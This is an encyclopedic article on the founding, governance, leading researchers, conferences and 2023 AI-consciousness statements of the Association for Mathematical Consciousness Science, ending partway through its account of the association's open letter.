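# The Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science: founding, structure and leadership

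## How a conference became an association

The Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science (AMCS) is an international body of scientists and philosophers who use mathematics to study consciousness, meaning subjective experience such as seeing red or feeling pain. It hosts the Models of Consciousness conference series, helps run online seminars, and has commented publicly on whether artificial systems could be conscious. Its published constitution is dated 8 January 2021. By then, the informal community from which AMCS grew had been meeting for about two and a half years, first online and then, in September 2019, at a conference in Oxford.

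### Mathematics and experience

The study of consciousness became a scientific field of its own in the early 1990s and has since produced many theories. A theory of consciousness, also called a model of consciousness, is a hypothesis about how experience relates to the brain or another physical system. Kleiner (2024), in *Mathematical Approaches in the Scientific Study of Consciousness*, puts the number in the field's journals at 39 or more. Johannes Kleiner, a central figure in this history, worked in theoretical physics at Hanover before moving to Munich and Bamberg. He thinks there are so many theories because almost nothing constrains them, and anyone can pick out a property of the brain, conjecture that it goes with experience, and call the result a theory.

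Kleiner defines mathematical consciousness science as the use and study of formal and mathematical methods in the scientific study of consciousness. He compares its place to that of mathematical physics within physics. The definition covers analysing experiments and concepts as well as building theories.

In an invented example, a person looks at red, orange and blue patches and rates how different each pair looks: 2 for red and orange, 7 for orange and blue, and 8 for red and blue. If each rating is treated as a distance, the colours become three points in a space. The points cannot lie on a single line, because the two shorter distances would then add up to the longest, and 2 + 7 is 9, not 8. They therefore form a triangle, which needs a plane. This means that the colours differ for this person in at least two respects, even though the person rated only how different each pair looked. If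 the rating for red and blue had been 10, no arrangement of points would have worked, because the straight path between two points is never longer than a path through a third.

Ordinary words are enough to say that orange looks more like red than like blue, but they are poor for saying how much more, and they don't show that one dimension is too few. A theory can use both facts. Suppose a theory claims that the felt difference between two colours is proportional to the difference between the patterns of brain activity that go with them. Then the patterns for red and orange must be a quarter as far apart as those for red and blue, because the felt differences are 2 and 8. If an experimenter finds them half as far apart, either the theory or the way of measuring is wrong. A theory that predicts only whether a person consciously sees red can't be tested this way, because it makes no claim about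 how one experience relates to another.

Kleiner sees this advantage in what he calls structural theories, which use mathematical spaces to describe experience. They cover both experiences and the relations between them, and they make more predictions that could fail. His example is global neuronal workspace theory, according to which a signal becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, a network that shares it widely across the brain. The theory currently explains how signals enter the workspace, but not what determines how the resulting experience feels. One could add that the contents of the workspace determine this completely, and structural tools would make that idea testable.

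So far the advantage is mostly unrealized. In 2024 Kleiner knew of only three structural theories, among them integrated information theory (IIT), which ties consciousness to how far a system's causal structure forms an integrated whole. None of the three yet reproduces the structures found in experiments on perception. It is also unclear whether a person's ratings should count as distances. Psychologists faced a similar question in 1932, when the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to decide whether psychology contained any measurement at all. The committee split, and psychologists responded by building formal theories of measurement. Kleiner notes that consciousness science has working measures but no such theory behind them.

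Kleiner is also wary of mathematics for its own sake. Using it to build theories of consciousness "is not obviously a good idea", he writes, because most existing theories don't use it, the science is making good progress anyway, and exactness can easily hold back a young line of research. He thinks formalising a theory requires a reason, and he gives several. Mathematical definitions carry no unintended meanings. Detailed accounts of the brain are often mathematical already, so a theory that refers to them may have to be as well. And a theory meant for determining whether any system is conscious, including a brain, a hurricane or a computer, needs a language that can describe them all.

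The last of these reasons depends on the disputed premise that a theory of consciousness should also hold for machines. Kleiner grants that it is fair to object that nobody expects this of a theory of human memory. BAMΞ, a research hub for the field at the University of Bamberg, goes further, seeing "ample reason to believe" that consciousness science needs mathematics to solve its central problem. Kleiner's more guarded position is easier to defend on the evidence of three structural theories.

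### From a mailing list to a constitution

The community's first traces are online announcements from 2018. In June, the organisers of Seminar Mind-Matter Relation 2018 invited a mailing list to hear Chetan Prakash, a mathematician from California (*Chetan Prakash's Talk on Tuesday!*, 2018). In November, they announced a talk by Robert Prentner, then at the University of California, Irvine, on giving spaces of experience a topological structure (*Talk by Robert Prentner next Tuesday*, 2018). The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2018) had announced a separate group in August, the Oxford Mathematics of Consciousness and Applications Network (OMCAN), to help researchers across the university share knowledge and seek funding together.

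The Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which funds research on basic questions in physics and neighbouring subjects, funded a larger effort. Ian Durham, a physicist at Saint Anselm College in New Hampshire, held the grant, with Kleiner and two Oxford researchers, Yakov Kremnitzer and Jonathan Mason, as co-investigators. In their summary, in FQxI's *Models of Consciousness*, they wrote that mathematicians and physicists had been interested in consciousness for some time but had mostly worked "in isolation and outside of the academic mainstream". The four proposed a conference series to remedy this. Their long-term aim was to create a new research area within the mathematics and physics communities, devoted to consciousness and the relation of mind and matter.

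A series was planned before the first conference met. Kleiner (2019), in *Conference Models of Consciousness, Oxford*, told a mailing list of computational neuroscientists about it on 22 February 2019. A fuller invitation, *Conference Models of Consciousness, Mathematical Institute, University of Oxford*, also from Kleiner, set out two goals. The scientific goal was to uncover the formal structures inside existing theories, so that researchers could compare them, generalise them and design tests. The social goal was to create a network of researchers, which Kleiner called a milestone of the project and thought essential if the field was to become visible and accepted.

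The conference ran from 9 to 12 September 2019 at Oxford's Mathematical Institute. The programme, OMCAN's *Models of Consciousness* (2019), lists 37 talks and eight discussion sessions, and shows how little the speakers had in common beyond their tools. On the first morning William Marshall presented IIT. Two talks later Adam Barrett argued that the theory's central quantity, its measure of integrated information, is not well defined, and that researchers should reject the theory in its current strong form but keep a weaker one. After lunch the physicist Roger Penrose argued that conscious understanding is something other than computation. The next day Peter Grindrod, an Oxford mathematician, described plans to simulate a cortex of a billion or more neurons, and suggested that network science could largely explain why there is an inner life at all. Despite their differences, the speakers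 could share a forum for debate and an expectation that theories be stated explicitly.

OMCAN's *Models of Consciousness Conference* records the hope that the conference would be the first of many, with Oxford as host every second year. The organisers also arranged a special issue of the journal *Entropy*, edited by Durham, Kleiner, Kremnitzer, Mason and Prentner and open for submissions until 28 February 2020. In the call for papers, Entropy's *Models of Consciousness*, the editors wrote that they hoped the issue would help to create a community. They required authors to make clear in what sense they used words such as "consciousness", and to write so that anyone with a master's degree in mathematics or theoretical physics could follow. They would not take papers that "merely gesture at some general mathematical structure". These requirements were sensible for a subject that attracts grand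 claims, and they amounted to a first set of rules for the field.

Smaller gatherings were to follow. Arsiwalla's *Workshop on Modelling Consciousness* invited researchers to a mountain cabin in the Austrian Alps from 21 to 28 March 2020 to discuss open questions instead of presenting finished results. Those dates fell in the first weeks of Europe's pandemic lockdowns.

The next step was in any case online. In *End of Seminar, Conference, Mailing List*, the two organisers of the 2018 seminar had already promised to start a successor after the Oxford conference, "provided that we both have jobs". On 12 April 2020, Kleiner (2020) announced the new seminar in *New Online Seminar Series*, together with Joanna Szczotka, Xerxes Arsiwalla, Sean Tull and Robin Lorenz. The speakers they had lined up included the well-known neuroscientists Anil Seth and Karl Friston. The organisers wanted more criticism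 than before, and asked whether mathematical approaches achieve anything that other approaches cannot, and if so, how. By 10 June they had held three talks and had 18 more to come that year. A collection of articles with the publisher Frontiers ran in parallel. Its editors kept most of the *Entropy* conditions, but particularly welcomed work that combined mathematics with philosophy or experiment.

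The 2018 seminar, the grant and the first conference had all been about "the mind-matter relation", but the new series appears in OMCAN's *Mathematical Consciousness Science* under the title the association soon adopted. The affiliation changed along with the name. The grant had placed the future research area among mathematicians and physicists, whereas AMCS places its work within the scientific study of consciousness and calls it complementary to non-mathematical approaches.

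OMCAN dates the founding to 8 January 2021, the date on the constitution. It says a public announcement followed on "14 April 2012", which must be a misprint, most likely for 2021.

### Why an association

AMCS gives two reasons for founding an association when there was already a conference. A growing number of researchers in different countries expected mathematics to play a significant part in explaining consciousness, and someone had to bring together a growing number of conferences, workshops, online seminars and special issues. The second reason fits the record well. Within about sixteen months of the Oxford meeting, overlapping but different sets of people had started a seminar series and two publishing projects and made plans for a workshop, with no body responsible for the whole.

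The association's five goals also include work that a conference committee would find hard to do. AMCS aims to connect researchers in a cooperative spirit, to support open-minded research of good quality, and to explain the field to other scientists, students and the public. It also aims to guide the field towards a shared sense of purpose, which includes helping researchers avoid and resolve personal conflicts. Lastly, it aims to raise money for these purposes and for research itself.

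Some of the same people were also trying to set up a research centre. In 2020, OMCAN won a starter grant from FQxI towards a Centre for Mathematical Approaches to Consciousness at Oxford. Two years later, Kremnitzer told Stuart (2022), in *The Math of Consciousness*, that there was now "a new international association" but the network was still looking for funds for a centre with professorships and postdoctoral posts. The association may have come first partly because it needed only members and a set of rules to begin, while a centre needed money for salaries.

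### Who founded it

Accounts conflict over who founded the association. Myers, in *Science Probes the Frontiers of Quantum and Mathematical Consciousness*, an article in the magazine *The Quantum Record*, credits only Lenore Blum, a computer scientist and former vice-president of the American Mathematical Society. But Myers also quotes the association's own website, according to which it grew out of "an informal community of researchers" who had run conferences, seminars and workshops for several years. Blum is not among the recorded organisers of the activities before 2021.

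| | FQxI grant | Oxford conference team, 2019 | *Entropy* issue | Alpine workshop (planned) | Online seminar, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johannes Kleiner | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ian Durham | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| Yakov Kremnitzer | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Jonathan Mason | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Robert Prentner | | yes | yes | | |
| Robin Lorenz | | yes | | | yes |
| Xerxes Arsiwalla | | | | yes | yes |
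| Joanna Szczotka | | | | yes | yes |
| Sean Tull | | | | yes | yes |
| Lenore Blum | | | | | |

Only Kleiner took part in all five, and the advisory board of the 2019 conference thanked him in particular for leading the work. Continuity after the founding supports the same conclusion. OMCAN's *Models of Consciousness 2022* (2022) shows that all six members of the 2019 team were again on the conference team for the Stanford conference of September 2022, which Blum opened as the association's president. Prentner (2025), in *Reflections on Models of Consciousness 6*, writes of having been involved with AMCS "since its inception", which is good evidence of early involvement but not quite a claim to have founded it.

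A World Science Festival biography calls Blum the "inaugural" president of AMCS, which may explain the magazine's version, since a first president can easily be mistaken for a founder. She may still have been one of several founders, because organising a seminar in 2020 was separate from adopting a constitution in 2021. AMCS names no founders in its own account of its origins, and no list of founding members has turned up. The evidence so far suggests that the association came out of the group that had set up the conference and the seminars, with Blum as its first president, but it is not known exactly who adopted the constitution on 8 January 2021.

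## Constitution, officers and members

### Goals and rules

AMCS lists five goals on its website, next to a link to its constitution. They are connecting researchers, supporting good research, guiding the field, explaining it to others and raising funds. These goals also cover helping students find people who work in the field and cooperating with anyone trying to set up research centres.

AMCS aims to guide the field by coordinating a discussion of what the field is for, but it does not claim the right to decide. Its aims of a cooperative atmosphere and scientific quality can conflict, because upholding quality sometimes means telling a colleague that a theory doesn't work. When they do, it matters who has authority in the association and how members can remove them.

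AMCS has not said enough publicly to establish who chooses the board and the president, how long they serve, what powers they have, who may vote, or how members can change the rules. The constitution presumably covers these matters, but the only provision AMCS describes on its website is subsection 21.2, an environmental commitment.

The *By-laws* of an older society, the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC), cover all these points in a few pages. ASSC's members come from neuroscience, philosophy and similar areas. A board of nine runs the society, made up of a president-elect, a president, a past president and six ordinary members. The board nominates each new president, the membership approves the choice, and the person then moves through the three presidential posts in three years. Voting members elect two of the six ordinary members each year for three-year terms,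 and nobody may serve more than two terms in a row. The board needs a two-thirds majority to spend more than $5,000. Either the board or 5% of the membership can propose a change to the by-laws, which must be approved by two-thirds of the members who vote.

If ASSC's members disliked their board, these rules would let them replace most of it within two years. It would be useful to know whether AMCS's members can do the same, because BAMΞ describes AMCS as the body that represents the field internationally.

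### Officers

Lenore Blum was president by September 2022, when she opened the Stanford conference. In April 2023 AMCS had four named officers: Blum as president, Johannes Kleiner as board chair, Jonathan Mason as vice chair and Robin Lorenz as treasurer. In 2022 OMCAN listed Lorenz as working at Cambridge Quantum, a quantum computing company. It is not clear how AMCS divides work between its president and board chair.

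Later records are sparse. The president, board chair and vice chair made a submission to the United Nations in September 2023, but AMCS did not name them in its announcement. The Pari Center, an educational centre in Italy, describes Kleiner as a current board member in its undated biography, *Johannes Kleiner*, which lists a talk he gave in February 2024. No dated source names the officers for 2025 or 2026. The World Science Festival calls Blum the "inaugural" president, which could equally mean that someone has succeeded her or that she was the first president and still in office.

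AMCS seems to have used a university's address. Kleiner's 2024 paper *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* gives the association's address as Geschwister-Scholl-Platz 1 in Munich. This is also the address of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, where Kleiner and Robert Prentner both worked.

### Members

AMCS reported a membership of over 150 researchers in April 2023, and Myers repeats this figure. The latest figure is from August 2024, when Kleiner wrote that "200+ researchers" had joined the community that AMCS represents. Both figures are minimums, and the later one may include people with looser ties to the association, so the rate of growth is uncertain.

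It is also unclear what AMCS requires of applicants. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, lists Prentner as an "Affiliated Member" of AMCS since January 2021. AMCS may therefore have several classes of membership, but a profile by another organisation is weak evidence. AMCS invited anyone with at least five published papers in any discipline, and PhD students who sent a summary of what they planned to write, to contribute to its experimental wiki, but this rule did not apply to membership of the association.

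ASSC has three classes of member. Students can join while they work towards a degree, and anyone with a university degree and an interest in the subject can become a non-voting member. Full voting members need a graduate degree in a relevant discipline and at least two peer-reviewed articles, or equivalent work, on the scientific, clinical or philosophical study of consciousness. Only they can elect the board or sit on it. People who don't meet these requirements can ask for an exception if two voting members support them. A committee decides which class each applicant belongs to. ASSC's *membership options* list membership at US$99 a year or US$750 for life.

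Rules like these would have been awkward for AMCS, whose founders wanted to attract mathematicians and physicists. A mathematician new to the subject may have many publications but none about consciousness, and in ASSC could join but not vote. AMCS may have chosen a more generous rule, but it has not described one on its website.

### The leaders' research

AMCS's leaders have no theory of consciousness in common, and they disagree about some basic matters. This makes the association less likely to end up promoting its leaders' favourite theory, which could easily happen in one this small.

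Blum took her doctorate at MIT and spent much of her career in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, as did her husband Manuel Blum, a founder of complexity theory and winner of the Turing Award. They presented the Conscious Turing Machine in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020). Alan Turing had made computation precise by describing an imaginary machine simple enough to reason about, and the Blums want to do the same for consciousness. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) explains that they also drew on the psychologist Bernard Baars, who compared consciousness to a theatre.

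Unlike Baars's theatre, the Blums' machine has no stage director. Many unconscious processors work at the same time and compete to get their information into the conscious arena. *CTM-AI* (2026), which describes a working version built from current AI models, illustrates the reason with the example of a forgotten name. People trying to remember someone's name don't know in advance whether a place, an event or some other memory will supply it. A director would not know which processor to call on, so all of them search at once and the competition decides whose information reaches the arena.

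*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) classes the machine as a true toy model, one that gives up detail for simplicity. Kleiner instead values how the Blums have worked the central ideas of several rival theories into one model. The Blums formally define "conscious attention" within the machine. In earlier papers they called it "conscious awareness". The new name is safer because a critic can accept that the machine attends to something without accepting that it feels anything.

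Mason, a mathematician at Oxford, begins with the relations between experiences. He has developed his theory since 2012, and its central quantity is expected float entropy. Mason (2015), in *Quasi-Conscious Multivariate Systems*, considers a system of nodes, such as neurons or groups of neurons, each of which can take one of a finite number of values. A function R gives every pair of nodes a number from 0 to 1 for how closely related they are, and a function U does the same for every pair of values. A state f of the system fits R and U well if closely related nodes have similar values. To measure the misfit, one takes each pair of nodes, finds the difference between R's number for the nodes and U's number for their current values, and adds up the differences. If d(f) is this total and P(f) is the probability of the state, the definitions are:

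- float entropy: fe(f) = log₂ (number of possible states g with d(g) ≤ d(f))
- expected float entropy: efe = the sum of P(f) × fe(f) over all possible states f

In an invented example, two neighbouring light sensors are each either dark or bright. Both are dark in 45% of observations, both are bright in 45%, and each of the two mixed states occurs in 5%. If R is 1 for the two sensors (closely related) and U is 0 for dark and bright (unlike), the two states in which the sensors agree fit perfectly, so each has a float entropy of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. All four states fit at least as well as a mixed one, so each mixed state has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The expected float entropy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 bits. If R is 0 instead (unrelated), the values swap and the expected float entropy is 1.9 bits. If U is 1 (dark and bright count as the same), every state fits equally well and the expected float entropy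 is 2 bits, the maximum.

The sensible reading, on which the sensors belong together and dark differs from bright, therefore has the lowest value. Mason proposes that a brain's states have meaning relative to the R and U that minimise this quantity. In vision, R would supply the geometry of the visual field and U the similarities between colours, which is why blue looks like turquoise and unlike red. The minimum arises because some brain states are much more probable than others, and the brain doesn't have to calculate it. *From Learning to Consciousness* (Mason 2019) attributes this bias to learning. If all four states of the two sensors were equally likely, the first two readings would tie at 1.5 bits and the system would define no relation.

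In *Model Unity and the Unity of Consciousness* (2021), Mason used the theory to ask why one person has a unified experience and two people do not. He says a system has model unity if dividing it into parts, each with its own best R and U, never gives a lower total. In preliminary tests, as expected, simulated left and right halves of one person's visual cortex had model unity, and two people's cortices taken together did not.

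The evidence is still indirect. Mason's tests used no brain data, and in the 2015 paper he used digital photographs. In one example he sampled five pixels in four shades of grey, which allows 1,024 possible states, and his methods in that paper could handle about a million states. Tests on photographs can show that the method finds relations in structured data, but not that anyone experiences those relations. Mason also disagrees with the Blums on a basic point, arguing that consciousness is not the output of an algorithmic process.

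Prentner has helped to organise the conferences from the start, though he was not one of the four officers in April 2023. According to his *CV*, he holds two doctorates from ETH Zürich, did research in physical chemistry, and has taught at ShanghaiTech University since March 2024. He worked as a research consultant for several organisations, including AMCS, in 2020 and 2021.

His project applies mathematics to phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the first-person point of view. ShanghaiTech University's *Mathematized phenomenology* (2025) summarises the aim as finding out what consciousness does, meaning how experiences relate to one another and form structures, rather than what it ultimately is. Someone listening to a melody, for example, hears the present note together with a trace of the last one and an expectation of the next. The philosopher Edmund Husserl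 described this threefold structure in words, and Prentner wants to describe it mathematically. He also uses topology to model how several perspectives on an object, such as a cup, fuse into one.

In *Artistic Mediation in Mathematized Phenomenology*, Prentner and Dobson expect mathematics to help partly because it can distinguish several senses of "sameness". Two hearings of a tune in different keys, for instance, have the same intervals but different notes. A good description of such structures could also limit what neuroscientists propose, since any brain process they put forward would have to produce those structures. The work is at an early stage. Prentner's model of how the parts of an experience make up a whole uses only sets and relations, and he regards it as groundwork for richer tools. Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026) argue in *We need to explain subjective experience* that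 the final explanation may not be mechanistic.

Kleiner completed a doctorate in mathematics at Regensburg in 2017 and began another in Munich in 2020, which led to a dissertation on the field itself, *Topics in Mathematical Consciousness Science* (2024). His best-known demand, made in work with Erik Hoel and Stephan Hartmann, is that any theory of consciousness, including those of his colleagues, must explain "why measures measure what they measure" if it is to be testable. The measures are the tools that researchers use to infer whether someone is conscious, and of what. Many of them depend on what people say or do.

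Suppose a theory predicts from a brain scan that a person sees red, and the person says "red". This supports the theory only if the person's answer depends on the experience. If the theory can't explain how it does, then one could in principle alter the part of the brain that, according to the theory, determines the experience, without changing the answer. The theory might then predict blue while the person still says "red". IIT faces this problem because it ties consciousness to feedback loops. One can "unfold" a network with loops into one that has no loops but gives the same outputs. According to IIT, only the network with loops is conscious, although both give identical reports.

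Kleiner thinks virtually every existing theory fails this test. Without it, an experimenter who found a mismatch could not tell whether the theory or the report was wrong. Mason's theory would also have to pass the test. Its definition of expected float entropy covers a system's states and the relations between them, but not how a person comes to report that blue resembles turquoise.

Kleiner is also more cautious than the Blums about machine consciousness. He writes that, for all anyone knows, only biological systems can be conscious, whereas the Blums think conscious AI is inevitable.

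## Conferences, seminars and shared resources

### The conferences

The Models of Consciousness (MoC) conference is the main place AMCS offers colleagues to debate their wide disagreements. The first was held in Oxford in 2019, before the association was founded. Six more were scheduled by the end of 2026.

| | Dates | Place |
|---|---|---|
| MoC2 | September 2021 | Online |
| MoC3 | 5–9 September 2022 | Stanford University |
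| MoC4 | September 2023 | University of Oxford |
| MoC5 | 30 September–4 October 2024 | University of Bamberg |
| MoC6 | 30 September–4 October 2025 | Hokkaido University, Sapporo |
| MoC7 | 12–16 October 2026 | University of Copenhagen |

AMCS has no venue of its own and relies on universities to host its conferences, so plans change. In their 2020 grant proposal, *Categorical Theories of Consciousness*, Kleiner, Tull and colleagues expected the second conference to meet at Stanford in 2021. It was held online instead, and Stanford hosted the following year's conference. A 2024 notice from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH), *Nihat Ay is giving an invited talk at "Models of Consciousness 2024"*, still listed Shanghai as the venue for 2026.

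The Sapporo meeting took almost a year to prepare. Prentner, its main organiser, had to assemble a team and an advisory board, find a place and a date, raise money, review applications and reserve rooms. Perhaps the hardest task was persuading busy senior researchers to travel to Sapporo for a week. The organisers expected about 40 people, but nearly 100 came, from five continents.

The programme had 8 invited lectures, 44 talks in parallel sessions, some shorter talks, a small session on quantum cognition and Buddhism, and 8 long discussion sessions. Participants proposed questions online, before and during the conference, and voted on them. After most of the invited lectures, they split into small groups, which the lecturer could join as an equal. Two of the most popular questions were whether biology is necessary for consciousness and whether mathematical formalism is indispensable or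 distracting in phenomenology. An association founded on the use of mathematics could easily have avoided the second question, and the organisers deserve credit for letting participants choose it.

Prentner takes the turnout as evidence of rapidly growing interest in such research. But the 2019 conference also had close to 100 participants, according to Kleiner and colleagues, so the two figures show no growth in attendance. The conference has widened its reach, though, as researchers from Japan, South Korea and China made up a significant part of the audience in Sapporo.

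The organisers also sought possible donors at Stanford in 2022. OMCAN's programme for the Thursday lists guests from foundations and Silicon Valley, who were to have a private introduction to the field, a showcase talk by Peter Grindrod, and drinks and dinner with the speakers. It is not known whether any of them gave money.

The plan for Copenhagen was more ambitious. In the Centre for the Philosophy of AI's *Models of Consciousness 2026*, AMCS promised joint work "towards a methodological and conceptual consensus", inspired by the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum physics. The precedent is awkward because physicists still argue about how to interpret quantum mechanics. In DGPhil's *Models of Consciousness conference (MoC7) 2026*, the organisers also advertised a "bottom-up transdisciplinary moderation", which seems to mean that the participants themselves would work out what they could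 agree on. The organisers called it an experiment that would make history in the field if it succeeded.

No report of the outcome had turned up by early December 2026, seven weeks after the conference was due to end, so it is not known whether the participants agreed on anything. They could realistically have agreed on a vocabulary or a standard for experiments, but not on a theory, given how much the association's own leaders disagree.

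### Online talks and workshops

The online seminar that began in 2020 reached more people than any conference with known attendance. Within months it had over 600 registered participants, and talks drew live audiences of over 150. OMCAN dates the series to 2020 and 2021, and it is unclear how regularly AMCS organised talks after that.

In late 2025, AMCS and BAMΞ, the research hub in Bamberg, organised two online talks. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, was scheduled to speak on 29 October about natural, bioengineered and hybrid embodiments of mind. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was scheduled to speak on 8 December about using embodied agents to reverse-engineer natural intelligence. Both talks were part of BAMΞ's first "sprint", a period of work on one topic, in this case mathematical phenomenology. The talks were open to the public, but people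 had to join BAMΞ's mailing list to find out how to attend. BAMΞ's *research activities* lists many more talks but names AMCS as co-organiser only for these two.

BAMΞ has also adopted the mountain workshop, one of the community's oldest formats. Researchers met in Dorfgastein, in the Austrian Alps, in 2019, and the 2020 workshop moved online because of the pandemic. OMCAN lists an "AMCS Cabin Workshop" for 2023. In March 2026, BAMΞ ran a cabin workshop in Dorfgastein with the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science. BAMΞ's *Computational Neurophenomenology Cabin Workshop* lists 18 places at €300 each, shared dormitories, possibly no internet, and cooking and cleaning shared by everyone. Participants were to introduce topics with half-hour talks on unsolved questions, and small groups would then hold 40 to 45 discussions over six days.

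AMCS and the Topos Institute, a non-profit centre for applied category theory, hosted a more specialised workshop, on category theory and consciousness, in Oxford on 15 and 16 April 2023. The organisers were Kleiner and Sean Tull, who worked at the quantum computing company Quantinuum. *Category Theory for Consciousness Science Workshop, Oxford, April 15-16* (Tull, 2023) listed Bob Coecke, Andrée Ehresmann and Nao Tsuchiya as invited speakers.

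Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes things by how they relate to one another rather than by what they are made of. Kleiner and Tull use a form of it that represents each process as a box, with wires for its inputs and outputs. For example, one box might turn light into a nerve signal, and another might turn that signal into a hand movement. Connecting the two boxes with a wire makes a single larger process, from light to movement. The rules for joining boxes are the same whether the boxes stand for events in a brain, steps in a program or quantum experiments.

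This helps in comparing theories of consciousness, which is hard because each has its own mathematics. One can read IIT, for instance, as a rule that assigns an experience to a physical system in a given state, along with a number, Φ, for the experience's intensity. In the version current in 2020, the rule applied only to fairly simple classical systems. Kleiner and Tull restated it in terms of boxes and wires. The restated rule gives the existing theory if the boxes stand for classical processes, and a quantum version that other researchers had proposed separately if the boxes stand for quantum processes.

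The workshop grew out of a grant to extend this method to other theories. FQXi's *Categorical Theories of Consciousness* lists three: global neuronal workspace theory, an idealist framework called Conscious Agent Networks, and predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. The researchers hoped to eventually unify the theories. At the Stanford conference in 2022, Tull presented predictive processing in the new language so that researchers could compare it with IIT. A common language can show exactly where two theories differ, but researchers still need experiments to find out which is right.

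Kleiner and colleagues had planned the workshop for 2021 and hoped to repeat it every year. It took place two years late, as the grant's concluding event, according to a notice in *Category Theory*. No record of a later edition has been found.

### Videos and the wiki

The same grant proposal included a promise to make talks freely available online. A YouTube channel called Mathematical Consciousness Science, the name of the 2020 seminar, carries recordings. Channel Galaxy, a site that recommends channels, lists talks by David Spivak from the category theory workshop, Stephen Wolfram on how features of consciousness seem to define the laws of physics, and Peter Gärdenfors on why people perceive the world as objects, actions and places. The Oxford Mathematical Institute also directed its readers to recordings of the 2023 conference. Recordings are especially useful in such a scattered field,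 where a student far from Oxford or Bamberg may have no nearby colleague who works on the subject. BAMΞ publishes most of its talks on a separate channel.

The Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science describes its wiki as an experiment and "a shared notepad", modelled on the nLab, where mathematicians and physicists collect notes on category theory. Researchers could use it to define concepts, set out the formal structure of existing theories or outline projects in progress. Contributions did not have to be polished, because others could improve them and correct mistakes directly. In its guidelines, the association asked people not to use the wiki to "sell" their own work.

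Contributors to the wiki had to have published five papers, though not necessarily on consciousness. This kept out casual editors, but wikis need many authors and the rule left few people eligible.

By April 2024 the wiki had 29 entries, apart from the main page and a list of authors. Judging by their titles, most explain concepts, such as introspection, qualia and the explanatory gap. Only two, on IIT and Mason's expected float entropy, are clearly about particular mathematical theories. The field has dozens of theories, so setting out their structure had barely begun. The site still had a fault that sometimes lost session data when people submitted text, and "Johannes" was working on it. No sign of later activity has turned up, and it is unclear whether anyone still uses the wiki.

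### Partners in Oxford and Bamberg

AMCS works closely with OMCAN and BAMΞ, and the three share some of their leading people. OMCAN, a network within the University of Oxford, calls itself an "institutional partner" of AMCS. Yakov Kremnitzer is its principal investigator, and Jonathan Mason, who was vice chair of AMCS in 2023, is its "network champion". OMCAN can use the university's rooms, and the Mathematical Institute hosted both the 2023 conference and OMCAN's free one-day *Mathematics of Consciousness Workshop* that July. OMCAN has received the FQXi grant towards a research centre and seed money from the university.

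BAMΞ is closer to being such a centre. The University of Bamberg has formally approved it and describes it as the first hub anywhere specifically for mathematical approaches to consciousness. Its founding members include Kleiner, who works at the university's Institute for Psychology, and Claus Carstensen, a dean there. Lenore Blum sits on its advisory board with the philosopher David Chalmers and the neuroscientist Anil Seth. BAMΞ co-organised the conferences in Sapporo and Copenhagen. It wants to provide "a dedicated institutional home", which it sees as the field's missing ingredient.

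Of the three, BAMΞ has the clearest evidence of premises. *Towards a Measurement Theory for Consciousness Science*, a PhilEvents notice for a February 2026 workshop, lists a street address for it in Bamberg. AMCS has used the address of a university building in Munich.

None of the three is known to have salaried staff of its own. BAMΞ's many associated researchers have posts elsewhere, and BAMΞ states that the title does not in itself make anyone a member of the university. The university did not state a budget when it announced the initiative. BAMΞ drew on two European research grants for the cabin workshop, a European Research Council grant to Seth and a Marie Skłodowska-Curie grant.

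Research money has mostly reached the field through grants to particular researchers. FQXi's awards for the first conference and the work on category theory went to Ian Durham and Tull, with their co-investigators. AMCS has no known research fund.

BAMΞ therefore gives the association a stronger partner, but one that does much of the same work. The four workshops of its first sprint drew nearly 500 registered participants, according to the University of Bamberg's *BAMΞ Concludes First Research Sprint on Mathematical Phenomenology*. Further sprints on measurement and AI consciousness were to follow. If BAMΞ continues at this pace, AMCS may be left mainly with its membership, the conference series and the task of speaking for the field.

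### The carbon levy

The association's conferences move between continents, which causes a lot of flying. Its constitution has a clause on the environment (subsection 21.2), which AMCS first applied on 15 November 2022, nearly two years after the date on the constitution and about two months after the Stanford conference. The 2021 conference had been online, so Stanford was the first that participants had to travel to.

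AMCS added a carbon levy to the registration fee and paid the proceeds to Atmosfair, a German non-profit that finances renewable energy in more than 15 countries. Such offsets fund cleaner energy elsewhere, which is supposed to prevent emissions equal to those from a flight.

| Conference | Raised | CO₂ offset | Price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2022 | €5,700 | 247.8 tonnes | €23.00 |
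| Oxford, 2023 | €5,117 | 222.4 tonnes | €23.01 |

AMCS compares the Stanford figure to about 40 return flights between Europe and San Francisco plus 20 return flights within the United States. The almost identical prices suggest that the tonnage depended on the money raised. At €23 a tonne, €5,700 pays for 247.8 tonnes, so AMCS probably passed on whatever the levy had raised. If so, the figures measure the tonnes that participants paid for, and the conferences' actual emissions may have been higher or lower. AMCS also thanks "all those who paid the levy", which may mean that some participants did not.

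The association kept a promise in its constitution two years in a row and published the amounts. No figures were found for Bamberg, Sapporo or Copenhagen, and it is not known whether the levy continued. Sapporo would have been a good test of the promise because its participants came from five continents.

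## Public statements on AI consciousness

AMCS made two public appeals about AI in 2023. It published an open letter in April, and three of its officers wrote to the United Nations in September. In both, AMCS argued that scientists can't yet tell whether an artificial system is conscious, and that finding out will require more support for consciousness research.

### The open letter

In spring 2023, an open letter hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a pause in giant AI experiments. AMCS then published its own letter, *The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research*, on 26 April.

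The signatories wrote that the abilities of new AI systems were growing much faster than anyone's understanding of those abilities, or of how well the systems fit human values. Language models such as ChatGPT are artificial neural networks, loosely modelled on the cortex of animal brains, and the signatories thought engineers would inevitably soon copy more of the brain's higher-level organisation. They wrote that AI with feelings, or even with human-level consciousness, was "no longer in the realm of science fiction".

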